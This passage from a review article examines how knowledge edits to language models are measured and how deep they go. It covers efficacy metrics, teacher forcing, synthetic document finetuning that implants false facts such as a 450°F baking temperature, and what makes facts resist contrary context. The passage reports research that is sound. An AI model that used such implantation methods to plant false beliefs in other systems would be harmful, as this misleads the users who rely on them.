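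### Ahead of the old answer, or ahead of every answer

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model name London as the capital of Poland, and the edited model gives London a probability of 0.30, Warsaw 0.25 and Kraków 0.45. The edit passes the efficacy test, with a magnitude of 0.05, because London is more probable than Warsaw, even though the model's top answer is Kraków.

Top-1 accuracy is a stricter measure that counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's most probable answer. The London edit fails this test. Any edit that passes it also passes the preference test, which compares the new answer only with the old one, so top-1 accuracy is never higher than the preference score on the same items.

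Researchers use the same names for both. Meng and colleagues themselves use "efficacy" for the preference test on CounterFact and for top-1 accuracy on zsRE, an older set of questions. More recent papers continue the confusion:

- *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) describes efficacy as correctly recalling the new answer, which sounds like top-1 accuracy. But it gives the preference test as the formula for its paraphrase score and says that the two calculations are similar.
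- Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, use top-1 accuracy for efficacy, generalization and specificity, including on CounterFact.
- Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, use the same three names on the same dataset and define efficacy only as "success rate".

The last two papers both test AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME designed to protect existing knowledge, and SPHERE, an addition to AlphaEdit by Liu, Gu and colleagues. Both papers use the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but their results are very different.

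| CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit efficacy | SPHERE efficacy | AlphaEdit specificity | SPHERE specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, after 15,000 edits | 4.37 | 52.89 | 0.57 | 5.01 |
| 2026 paper, after 2,000 edits | 99.23 | 99.75 | 77.16 | 74.84 |

The number of edits explains some of the gap, since damage accumulates, but it can't explain the specificity scores. In the 2025 paper, the model's specificity was only 18.09 before any edits, and 2,000 edits are very unlikely to have raised it to 77. The 2026 figures are close to what the preference test would give.

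The scores of failed edits are another clue to which formula a paper used. After 2,000 edits with MEND, GPT-2 XL scored 49.70, 49.62 and 50.42 on the three CounterFact measures in *MetaKE*, but only 0.24 for efficacy on zsRE. A model wrecked by editing may give the old and new answers almost arbitrary probabilities, so each is more probable about half the time. Under top-1 accuracy, the same model scores close to zero, as a method called MEMIT did on all three measures in the 2025 paper. A score of 50 can therefore mean that half the edits worked or that the model no longer works at all. Researchers could avoid most of this ambiguity by printing the formula and the unedited model's scores.

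### Letting the edited model write its own answer

Even top-1 accuracy can overstate how well an edit worked if the tester gives the model part of the correct answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined a common practice called teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct preceding tokens at each step, regardless of what the model would have written.

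One of their questions is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the target answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose each name is one token and the edited model would begin its answer with "Walter". Under teacher forcing, the tester marks the first token wrong, then feeds in "Horacio" and has the model predict the next token. "Coppola" is easy to guess after "Horacio", so the model gets half the marks even though it would have given a different answer on its own.

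Yang and colleagues built a test closer to ordinary use. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited the correct answer into its weights, let it write freely and had a second model judge the result. With each edit made separately to the 2023 model Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods scored between 1.2% and 61.1%. They averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. The average on CounterFact also fell, from 96.5% to 55.7% across three models, so harder questions were not the main reason for the drop.

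They then changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. These are averages over five methods:

| Change to the test | Question alone | Question with task instructions |
|---|---|---|
| From supplied tokens to the model's own | 97.1% to 93.1% | 80.5% to 61.3% |
| From cutting the answer at the target's length to letting it end naturally | 90.6% to 29.8% | 54.5% to 34.4% |

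Supplying the correct tokens adds four points to the score when the test prompt is identical to the one used for the edit, and 19 points when the prompt also contains instructions. Cutting the answer short inflates the score more, because it hides errors that follow the correct answer. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel, then kept repeating his name. Another answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

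After some of these edits, the model gave the right answer but then kept generating text. A researcher studying how models store facts might reasonably count the Röntgen edit as a success, but a company correcting its chatbot could not. Reporting the results with and without the cut would be useful to both.

### How deep an edit goes

An edited model can give the new answer to a direct question but fail to use it anywhere else. Researchers test for this by asking about consequences of the edited fact, casting doubt on it, and examining the model's internal states.

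Cao and colleagues ran the first two kinds of test on sets of only 120 edits, so a difference of less than about ten points may be due to chance. For Llama 2 7B, they compared an in-context edit, which puts the new fact in the prompt, with ROME and with MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers.

| Share of tests passed | In-context | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer, original wording | 100% | 100% | 100% |
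| New answer, other wordings | 89% | 81% | 83% |
| Unrelated facts unchanged | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| New answer despite doubt, first type of prompt | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| New answer despite doubt, second type of prompt | 5% | 41% | 54% |
| Consequences, first type of question | 6% | 20% | 18% |
| Consequences, second type of question | 0% | 4% | 3% |

The consequence questions, which come from a different dataset, require the model to combine the new fact with another one. If Poland's capital has become London, for example, the river running through Poland's capital should be the Thames. Both weight edits passed every direct test in the first row but very few of the consequence questions.

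Resisting doubt and drawing consequences are also separate abilities. With Cao and colleagues' own method, which adjusts a model's internal states as it runs, this model passed at least 97% of the doubt tests but correctly answered only 7% of one kind of consequence question and 25% of the other.

*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tested whether the old fact could still be recovered after an edit. Suppose an edit moves Harry Potter from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another school in the same fictional world. If the model still says that he belongs to Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is part of Hogwarts, a user can infer the old fact from those two answers. In a case study of AlphaEdit, more than 80% of the samples still led back to the original fact through chains like this.

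It isn't obvious that the edit should have prevented this. Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts, and the edit did not mention Harry's house. An editor that removed every link to Hogwarts would damage correct facts, so the score partly depends on how one thinks a rational reader would revise connected beliefs.

### Prompts, weight edits and synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran a broader set of depth tests on 24 false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which each fact was true, and used it to implant the fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

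- **Prompting:** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Weight editing:** they split the description into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic document finetuning:** they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts consistent with the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

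The researchers tested whether the model used the facts by giving it tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and unclear responses were left out. Prompting and synthetic documents both affected the model's responses, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Weight editing mostly did not affect them.

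The prompted models did much worse than the document-trained models when challenged. The researchers told the models that their training had included something false, asked them to find errors in a text that repeated the false fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Letting a document-trained Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference.

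Even a document-trained model could be inconsistent. One such model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It applied this law to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal states as input, to separate true general-knowledge statements from false ones. They then applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe mostly labelled the implanted fact true and the real one false. Because the prompted facts did not persist when the model was challenged, this result alone is weak evidence of a lasting change.

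A stricter probe looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements in a smaller Llama model. It found one for most of the falsehoods. The exceptions were claims about recent events that had been implanted by training on synthetic documents, including all such claims about events after the model's training cutoff. A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

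The comparison favors document training in some ways. The model trained on about 20 million tokens about each fact, at roughly 500 tokens per document, while AlphaEdit had to insert a long story through a format built for single statements. The results show that extensive training can implant a false fact deeply, but they are weaker evidence of how well AlphaEdit handles the short corrections it was designed for.

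In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Greater variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased use of the fact in indirect tasks. Efficacy scores would therefore have been about the same for the shallow and deep versions.

### Editing the prompt or editing the weights

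Unlike a fact placed in the prompt, a weight edit carries over to new conversations, but later edits can undo it. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 100 facts in five batches, success on the first batch fell sharply as they added the others. After 1,000 edits, one at a time, fine-tuning still produced the right answer 40.5% of the time, while the other methods averaged about 3%.

In-context and weight edits also differ in their side effects. Cao and colleagues found that the in-context edit changed most answers about unrelated facts, but this effect ends with the conversation. Damage from weight edits affects every user and accumulates. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits, the average score for leaving unrelated answers intact was 21.3%. GRACE, a method that stores its edits in a separate module, scored 100% on that test but answered only about 2% of the edited questions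 correctly.

Edits can also damage a model's broader skills. Liu, Gu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on mathematics, inference and reading questions after up to 15,000 edits. The older methods brought its scores close to zero, while SPHERE kept them near their original level by keeping each change away from the main directions in the weight matrix.

The two kinds of edit can also interact. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* uses a stricter specificity test that puts the edited statement before the neighboring question: "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". A weight edit that doesn't change the model's answer about the Louvre in the ordinary test may fail this one, because the prompt now also mentions Rome.

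When a model scores well on an in-context edit, it may only be copying an answer it has just read. Cao and colleagues' near-zero results on doubt and consequences are consistent with this, but Slocum and colleagues found that a long, persuasive prompt did influence a 70-billion-parameter model's indirect reasoning. Some of the shallowness Cao and colleagues found may therefore come from their older, smaller model and the form of their prompt.

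A success score for a weight edit shows that the model now gives the new answer to a particular wording of the question. It doesn't measure context sensitivity, because the edit replaced the prior answer before the test began. To measure context sensitivity, a researcher has to contradict the edited fact, as Slocum and colleagues did in their debates. Some models kept their implanted facts through those debates. If a user had correctly said to bake a cake at 350°F, one of these models would probably have told them to use 450°F.

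## What makes a fact hard to change

A model may accept one false sentence and reject another of the same form. Researchers have linked the difference to five properties of the fact or of the proposed change.

| Property | What it means | How researchers estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | How often the subject appears in training text | Wikipedia page views, links or counts of mentions |
| Confidence | How probable the model's prior answer is | Token probabilities, or asking the same question many times |
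| Stability over time | Whether the true answer changes in the world | The type of fact, or how often people edit it in a database |
| Consistency during training | Whether the model kept getting the fact right as training went on | Saved copies of the model from different stages of training |
| Distance | How different the new answer is from the old one | Numerical difference, broad categories, or how improbable the new answer was |

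These properties often go together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, models are usually more confident about famous subjects. But a fact can be popular and still change often, like the name of Britain's prime minister, or be obscure and permanent, like the birthplace of a minor medieval bishop.

A subject's popularity is an imperfect estimate of how well a model knows facts about it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), English Wikipedia page views correlated at 0.77 with how well models recognized facts about 78 entities. But models don't necessarily know every fact about a famous subject. For moderately prominent entities, they scored 0.61 on names and 0.53 on years, which suggests that each fact needs its own exposure in training.

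*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) counted that exposure directly by training small models on English Wikipedia and labelling the people, places and things that each passage mentions. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted a model's accuracy better than page views did.

A model's confidence in a fact is hard to measure, because asking one question repeatedly can make a poorly learned fact look secure. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes answers that a model keeps giving to the same question but that are inconsistent with its answers to neighboring questions. Another model rated the facts for popularity from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 for facts with consistent answers across neighboring questions and about 4 for the others.

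### Confidence and distance

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured the effects of confidence and distance on the same questions. They had GPT-4o write nearly 1,300 questions from source texts on six subjects: drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They then altered the answer in each source passage by a set amount:

- They multiplied doses, records and figures from the news by factors between 0.1 and 10.
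- They moved years by 20 to 100 years in either direction.
- They gave names and places a slight, significant or comical change. "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

The six models tested are now old, so the results are historical. The table shows how often each model adopted the passage's answer when only one of the two sources was right.

| Model | Passage wrong, prior answer right | Passage right, prior answer wrong |
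|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

All six models adopted correct answers more often than false ones, although nothing in the prompt marked a passage as right or wrong. Confidence and distance may explain much of this, since models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, and altered passages often contain something odd.

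For the three models that exposed token probabilities, Wu and colleagues compared the probability of the model's prior answer with how often the model followed the passage. In all six subject areas, models followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their prior answer. For each ten-point rise in confidence, the rate fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points. Even at the steepest slope, the rate would fall by only 45 points from no confidence to complete confidence, so a model that is sure of its answer may still give it up.

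Models also adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the original. At the same size of alteration, Claude Opus followed false passages 30% less often than GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found the same effect using difficulty ranks. Models accepted Kandahar as Afghanistan's capital more readily than they accepted Michael Jackson.

The distance measure has a weakness, though. Wu and colleagues describe it as the gap between the passage and the model's prior answer, but their graphs use the gap between the altered passage and the original one. These are the same only if the model's prior answer was correct. For example, if the correct dose is 10 mg but the model's prior answer and the altered passage are both 20 mg, the graph would record a doubling even though the passage agrees with the model.

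A model's confidence also helped predict whether its prior answer or the context was right. Wu and colleagues ranked the probabilities of a model's answers without context, and separately those of its answers with context. For each question, they kept whichever of the two answers ranked higher in its own list. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, whereas restoring prior answers at random, with the same rate of wrongly kept answers, gave 57.5%. But the method also made GPT-4o reject correct passages in favor of its own wrong answers about four times as often as before.

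### Popularity and previous answers

Wu and colleagues did not test popularity. Jeripity Venkata did, using current models and 450 questions from PopQA, mostly about creative works such as films and books. The questions fall into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, from 27 to 373 for the obscure group and from 2,893 to 492,490 for the famous one. Each model answered every question in four ways:

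1. with no context
2. after one sentence that stated a false answer
3. after a message that quoted the model's own earlier answer and then stated the false one
4. in a second turn of conversation, with its own answer already in place as its previous reply, after a message that a new source disagreed

The table shows how often the models gave the false answer. The last two columns divide up the results of the two-turn conversation.

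| Model | Correct with no context | One sentence | Answer quoted to it | Two-turn conversation | Obscure subjects | Famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
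| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

After a single sentence stated a false answer, four of the five models gave that answer so often that the subject's popularity could hardly affect the rate. Llama was the exception, giving the false answer after 94.7% of the sentences about obscure subjects and 72.0% of those about famous ones.

In the two-turn conversation, popularity mattered for every model except perhaps Gemini, whose small effect disappeared under some ways of counting answers that matched neither claim. A regression puts the size of the effect at a 31% to 40% fall in the odds of following the false claim each time page views rise by a factor of about 2.7. Still, Claude and GPT-5.5 gave up their answers about famous subjects roughly seven times in ten. (In its discussion of safety, the paper gives GPT-5.5's rate for famous subjects as 94.6%, but its own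 table shows that this is the rate for obscure ones.)

Jeripity Venkata attributes the change between the one-sentence and two-turn tests to the model having committed to an answer. This may be right, but only the two-turn prompt included the words "New source disagrees", and a model might become more careful simply because someone has pointed out a disagreement. Adding those words to the one-sentence prompt would show how much they matter.

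It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to popularity itself. Without context, the models got between 38% and 60% of the questions wrong, and these failures were probably more common for obscure subjects. If a model's original answer was a guess or "I don't know", there is little reason for it to reject a new one. In the test that quoted the model's answer back to it, Llama adopted the false claim on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong, compared with 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference in that test, though three of them adopted nearly every claim. The main regressions don't control for whether the model's original answer was correct. A better test of popularity would compare famous and obscure subjects only on questions the model had originally answered correctly.

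Distance may also play a part. Software picked the false answers at random from things of the same type, and some were absurd. One made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of US senator Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which was first broadcast decades after his death. A model needs to know something about the subject to notice such absurdities, so false claims about famous subjects may seem more distant. After dropping the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the single sentence, Jeripity Venkata still found an effect of popularity for Llama in the two-turn test, but about half as strong.

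### Telling the model which source to use

How firmly a model keeps its answer also depends on the instructions. Jeripity Venkata took 100 of the questions and showed each model the same false sentence under two instructions. The first was to use only the document, and the second was to use its own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

With the first instruction, whenever any of the five models gave an answer that matched one of the two claims, it matched the false one. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer when told to use their own knowledge.

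| Model | Share of answers matching either claim | Number out of all 100 questions | Obscure subjects | Famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 11.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 55.9% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 76.5% | 39.4% |

Switching from one instruction to the other changes the result by between 29 and 94 percentage points. For every model except DeepSeek, this change is larger than any effect of popularity in the study. Gemini, which almost always gave way in conversation, rarely did so here. Its behavior in conversation therefore reflects its default, and doesn't show that it can't rely on its own knowledge.

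The first two columns differ because the published overall rates appear to leave out answers that matched neither claim, while the rates for each popularity group include them. If so, Gemini avoided the false answer without giving the true one on about 49 of the 100 questions. Some of these responses may have been refusals or wrong guesses.

The effect of popularity is still visible for Llama and DeepSeek under this instruction, but it is much less certain for the other three models. Each group has only 33 or 34 questions, so Claude's fall from 11.8% to zero is a difference of four questions.

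### Facts that change over time

A model might learn several answers to a question whose answer changes, such as who holds a political office. Having several answers could make each one weaker and easier to replace, or it could make a new answer harder to establish because it has more competitors. Many conflict tests don't address this question because they use facts that rarely change. Fouilhé and colleagues, for instance, say their study of capitals doesn't cover change over time.

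In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues compared three kinds of fact:

- 2,500 static facts, which nobody had edited in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia
- 2,495 temporal facts, which had more than one edit
- 694 disputable facts, which they found by looking for editors who undid each other's changes in controversial Wikipedia articles

The researchers tested three models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 7 billion parameters. They asked each model questions with and without a Wikipedia passage that contained one of two answers. For static and temporal facts, the passage contained either the original answer or a similar substitute. They called a model persuaded if it switched to the passage's answer, and stubborn if it repeated the answer it had given without the passage even though the passage contained a different one.

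| Model | Static: persuaded (stubborn) | Temporal: persuaded (stubborn) | Disputable: persuaded (stubborn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 78.4% (6.2%) | 61.0% (9.4%) | 63.8% (9.4%) |
| Mistral | 70.5% (5.4%) | 51.6% (7.0%) | 62.5% (6.5%) |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% (6.9%) | 44.8% (7.5%) | 59.5% (7.4%) |

For temporal facts, which change over time, the share of persuaded cases was 17 to 19 points lower than for static facts, while the share of stubborn cases was only 1 to 3 points higher. Most of the drop in persuaded cases must therefore correspond to a rise in cases that were neither, such as when the model changed its answer to something the passage didn't support. The researchers concluded that temporal facts are harder to update, but the models may have had more difficulty using the passages about them, rather than relying more on what they had learned.

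The models also had little prior knowledge that could compete with the new information. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment after correcting an error in the code that calculated accuracy without context, and found that the models knew only 17% to 23% of the static facts and 12% to 18% of the temporal ones.

### The coherent persuasion score

Marjanović and colleagues also wanted to measure changes in the answer distribution without counting differences in wording. Their coherent persuasion score works as follows:

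1. Sample ten answers without the passage and ten with it.
2. In each set, use a second model to group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. For each group, average the token probabilities behind its answers.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between every group from one set and every group from the other, and take the average.

The last step can produce a positive score even when nothing has changed. Suppose a model answers Warsaw half the time and Kraków the other half, with or without the passage. Two of the four comparisons match a city with itself and give zero, but the other two compare Warsaw with Kraków, so the average is above zero. The average also gives a group with one stray answer as much weight as a group of nine answers.

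On this score, answers moved only slightly more for static facts than for temporal ones (6.87 against 6.59 for Llama 2), and they moved least for disputable facts (5.60).

### Does popularity or stability matter more?

Marjanović and colleagues used a regression to compare predictors of persuasion among the temporal facts. They put each predictor on a common scale, so a coefficient of −0.08 means a larger reduction than one of −0.05.

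| Model | Number of edits | Popularity of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Mistral | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Augenstein, one of the researchers, later described changeability as the strongest and most consistent predictor. These figures support that only for Llama 2 and, narrowly, Qwen2. The popularity of the subject also had a separate negative effect. For Mistral and Qwen2, the two popularity effects add up to −0.09 and −0.10, which is larger in size than the effect of edits. All the predictors together explained only 12% to 20% of the variation, depending on the model.

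Jeripity Venkata found a much clearer result in the other direction. In a regression on the two-turn conversations, the coefficient for page views was −0.92, while the coefficient for edits was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The paper attributes the difference between the two studies to the facts they sampled. PopQA mostly contains facts that never change, such as who directed a film, while *DYNAMICQA* includes some that do, such as who is prime minister.

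That explanation doesn't work as it stands, because Marjanović and colleagues also took their static and temporal facts from PopQA. Only the disputable facts came from elsewhere, and the regression above did not use them. Other differences between the studies seem more promising:

- **What counts as an edit.** Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact. Jeripity Venkata counted all edits to the subject's entry, so a change to any detail about Rand Paul would count as instability in who his father is.
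- **The range of popularity.** Jeripity Venkata chose equal numbers of obscure, middling and famous subjects. Marjanović and colleagues kept PopQA's natural mix, which is mostly obscure. A wider range makes an effect of popularity easier to detect.
- **The test itself.** Jeripity Venkata used newer models, single false sentences and a previous answer, while Marjanović and colleagues used older models and whole passages with no previous answer.

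The choice of facts does matter in a related dispute over whether changeable facts are easier to update. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) proposed in *MuLan* that they are, and their results supported this. They classified facts by type, so a country's president counts as changeable whether or not anyone has edited the entry. They also measured updating differently, by telling a model to imagine that a false statement is true and counting how often it completed the next sentence accordingly.

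Dey and colleagues tested whether the facts or the measure caused the disagreement by using each study's measure on the other study's facts. These are the results for Llama 2 Chat:

| Facts | Measure | Changeable facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MuLan* | Successful updates | 52.4% | 38.7% |
| *MuLan* | Coherent persuasion score | 7.12 | 5.95 |
| *DYNAMICQA* | Successful updates | 26.6% | 44.3% |
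| *DYNAMICQA* | Coherent persuasion score | 6.61 | 6.86 |

For this model, the direction of the result reverses when the facts are switched, but not when the measure is. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. The reversal is probably due to using edits to identify changeable facts. Of the 2,495 temporal facts in *DYNAMICQA*, 1,369 had only two edits, which could easily be corrections or changes of spelling. The dataset also includes questions about film directors, and a film's director doesn't change after its release. Marjanović and colleagues' result may therefore apply more to facts that editors have corrected than to facts that change.

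This makes *MuLan* the better evidence about genuinely changeable facts, but its result doesn't hold for every model. When Dey and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on the *MuLan* facts, the 4-billion-parameter model updated changeable facts more often than unchangeable ones (47.4% versus 37.7%). For the 1-billion and 12-billion versions, the two rates differed by less than one percentage point.

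Differences in confidence could explain some of this. Without context, models were less confident about changeable facts than stable ones in *MuLan*, but very slightly more confident about them in *DYNAMICQA*. In both datasets, then, models tended to update less on facts they were more confident about. But the confidence gap in *DYNAMICQA* is only 0.01 to 0.04, which seems too small to account for the large differences in updating. Popularity is currently the better supported predictor of the two, though it may matter mainly because it determines whether the model knows the answer at all.

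### Answers that fluctuated during training

Because Gottesman and colleagues trained their own models and saved copies along the way, they could study how a fact's history in training affects later attempts to change it. They took PopQA questions that at least one saved copy of a 1-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. They phrased each question as an unfinished sentence and placed a false statement before it, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". They counted this in-context edit as successful if the model continued with "Rome".

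Edits worked best when the subject and the true answer had appeared together in 1 to 10 training steps, and less well when they had done so in 100 or more. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that models' answers about familiar entities tend to be less susceptible to change. Very early in training, between 58% and 78% of edits succeeded, depending on how often the subject and answer had appeared together. Facts whose subject and answer were strongly associated became harder to edit after about one pass through the training text, while those with weaker associations became harder, then easier, then harder again.

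A model also adopted a false answer more readily if that answer had rarely appeared with the subject, although one might expect closely associated answers to be easier to accept. When the two often appear together, the model may have already learned a different relationship between them, such as that Rome has a French embassy. Researchers should therefore measure how often an answer appears with the subject separately from how plausible it is.

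Gottesman and colleagues counted how often the model's answer to each question switched between right and wrong across six saved copies from the later part of training. The more often it had switched, the more often an edit to the final model succeeded. The regression coefficient was 0.54, which corresponds to about 72% higher odds of success for each extra switch if the predictor is the number of switches.

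The researchers left out facts on which the model had never switched, so the result compares unstable facts with even less stable ones. It doesn't show how either group compares with facts the model had answered correctly throughout. The final model may also have been wrong about some of the facts that fluctuated. The edit didn't have to displace a correct answer in those cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether an unsteady history makes a known fact easier to change. Splitting the results by whether the final model knew the answer would settle this.

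It would also be hard to use this measure on most commercial models, since outsiders rarely have access to copies saved during training.

### Do the same facts resist weight edits?

A fact that resists a contradicting sentence might still be easy to change in the model's weights. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, looked for facts on which weight edits tend to fail. They call a new fact perplexing if the model considers it improbable beforehand, and they define two quantities:

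perplexingness = −log(probability of the new answer before the edit)

ineffectiveness = −log(probability of the new answer after the edit)

If an edit raises London's probability from 0.01 to 0.50, perplexingness is 4.6 and ineffectiveness is 0.7, using natural logarithms. Ge and colleagues tested 2,000 CounterFact edits on three older models. They used fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows the correlations between perplexingness and ineffectiveness.

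| Model | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

All twelve correlations are positive and statistically significant, but some are tiny. With ROME on GPT-J, perplexingness explains less than half a percent of the variation in ineffectiveness.

The size of a correlation is also a poor measure of how hard the edits were. If an editing method were so weak that it changed nothing, the probabilities before and after the edits would be identical and their correlation would be 1. A strong method that made nearly every new answer almost certain would leave little variation to explain, so the correlation could be low.

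Ge and colleagues then tested whether abstract facts are harder to edit. They built 99 pairs of false statements, each with one specific statement and one more abstract one. In one pair, the specific statement is that the British Shorthair, a breed of cat, is a breed of dog, and the abstract statement is that cats are plants. All three models assigned lower probabilities to the more abstract statements. MEMIT was significantly less effective on these statements in both GPT-2 models, and so was ROME, but only in GPT-2 XL. Neither method showed a difference in GPT-J, and fine-tuning and LoRA showed none in any model. Abstraction can therefore make a fact harder to edit, depending on the method and the model.

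Improbable new answers thus seem harder to introduce through either the prompt or weight edits, as the effect of distance in *ClashEval* also suggests. Confidence in the old answer made models less likely to follow the context in *ClashEval*, but Ge and colleagues report that the old answer's probability had no significant correlation with the success of weight edits. They describe this only as an early test and give no figures, so it needs repeating. The result would make sense for ROME, though, because ROME calculates whatever change to the weights will produce the new answer, while a sentence in the prompt isn't adjusted for the strength of the old one.

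Popular facts may be harder to change with a contradicting sentence but easier to damage by accident when someone updates a connected fact. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) tested four models, measuring a fact's popularity by how many facts in a database point to the same answer. In all four, correct answers about popular facts were more likely than those about obscure facts to become incorrect after a nearby update, including updates up to five links away.

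These experiments used different models, facts and definitions of popularity, so they can't show whether any particular fact resists both kinds of change. To find out, a researcher would have to take one set of facts that a model knows, contradict each in the prompt, edit each separately in the weights, and check whether both methods fail on the same facts.

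## How evidence and task alter the result

The same model can change its answers much more readily in one study than in another, even when both test the same kind of fact. The researchers may have supplied different evidence, given the model different instructions for using it, or surrounded it with different text. Any of these choices can affect the result more than the properties of the fact do.

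### Altered passages and newly written ones

In a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, models often kept their original answers after software replaced the answer in a passage. Xie and colleagues suspected that the passages were part of the reason. In one of their examples, software replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the capital of the USA but left in a mention of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C.

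"Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth" tested eight models from 2023 with two kinds of contrary evidence: passages with the answer swapped, as in the 2021 study, and passages that ChatGPT wrote to support the new answer. In one of the ChatGPT passages, Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a government website and a royal palace given as evidence. After checks on the passages and on the models' prior answers, between 3,787 and 9,544 of the 14,267 PopQA questions remained, depending on the model. Each model then chose between its prior answer, the new answer and "Uncertain".

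The models often kept their prior answers when given passages with swapped answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but mostly abandoned them when given newly written passages. When two passages supported the new answer and none supported the old one, the memorization ratio on PopQA was between 1.7% and 15.8%. The written passages were more coherent, but they also argued for the answer more directly, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference.

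Many of ChatGPT's changed answers on PopQA were probably corrections, so these low ratios don't mean that the models were almost always fooled. When a model's prior answer was wrong, Xie and colleagues used the true answer as the new one, and ChatGPT had answered about as many PopQA questions wrongly as correctly.

The memorization ratio also varied with the kind of question. Vicuna-7B's ratio was 1.7% on PopQA but 44.9% on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning.

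Current models also respond differently to different evidence. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models on multiple-choice questions that all five could answer unaided. Taken together, the models chose the false answer most of the time on Xie and colleagues' questions. They chose it even more often on new questions about psychology, economics and health, for which a model had selected the most believable wrong option as the false answer. They usually rejected the false answer on FaithEval, a dataset whose passages contradict common knowledge more openly.

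### Evidence on both sides

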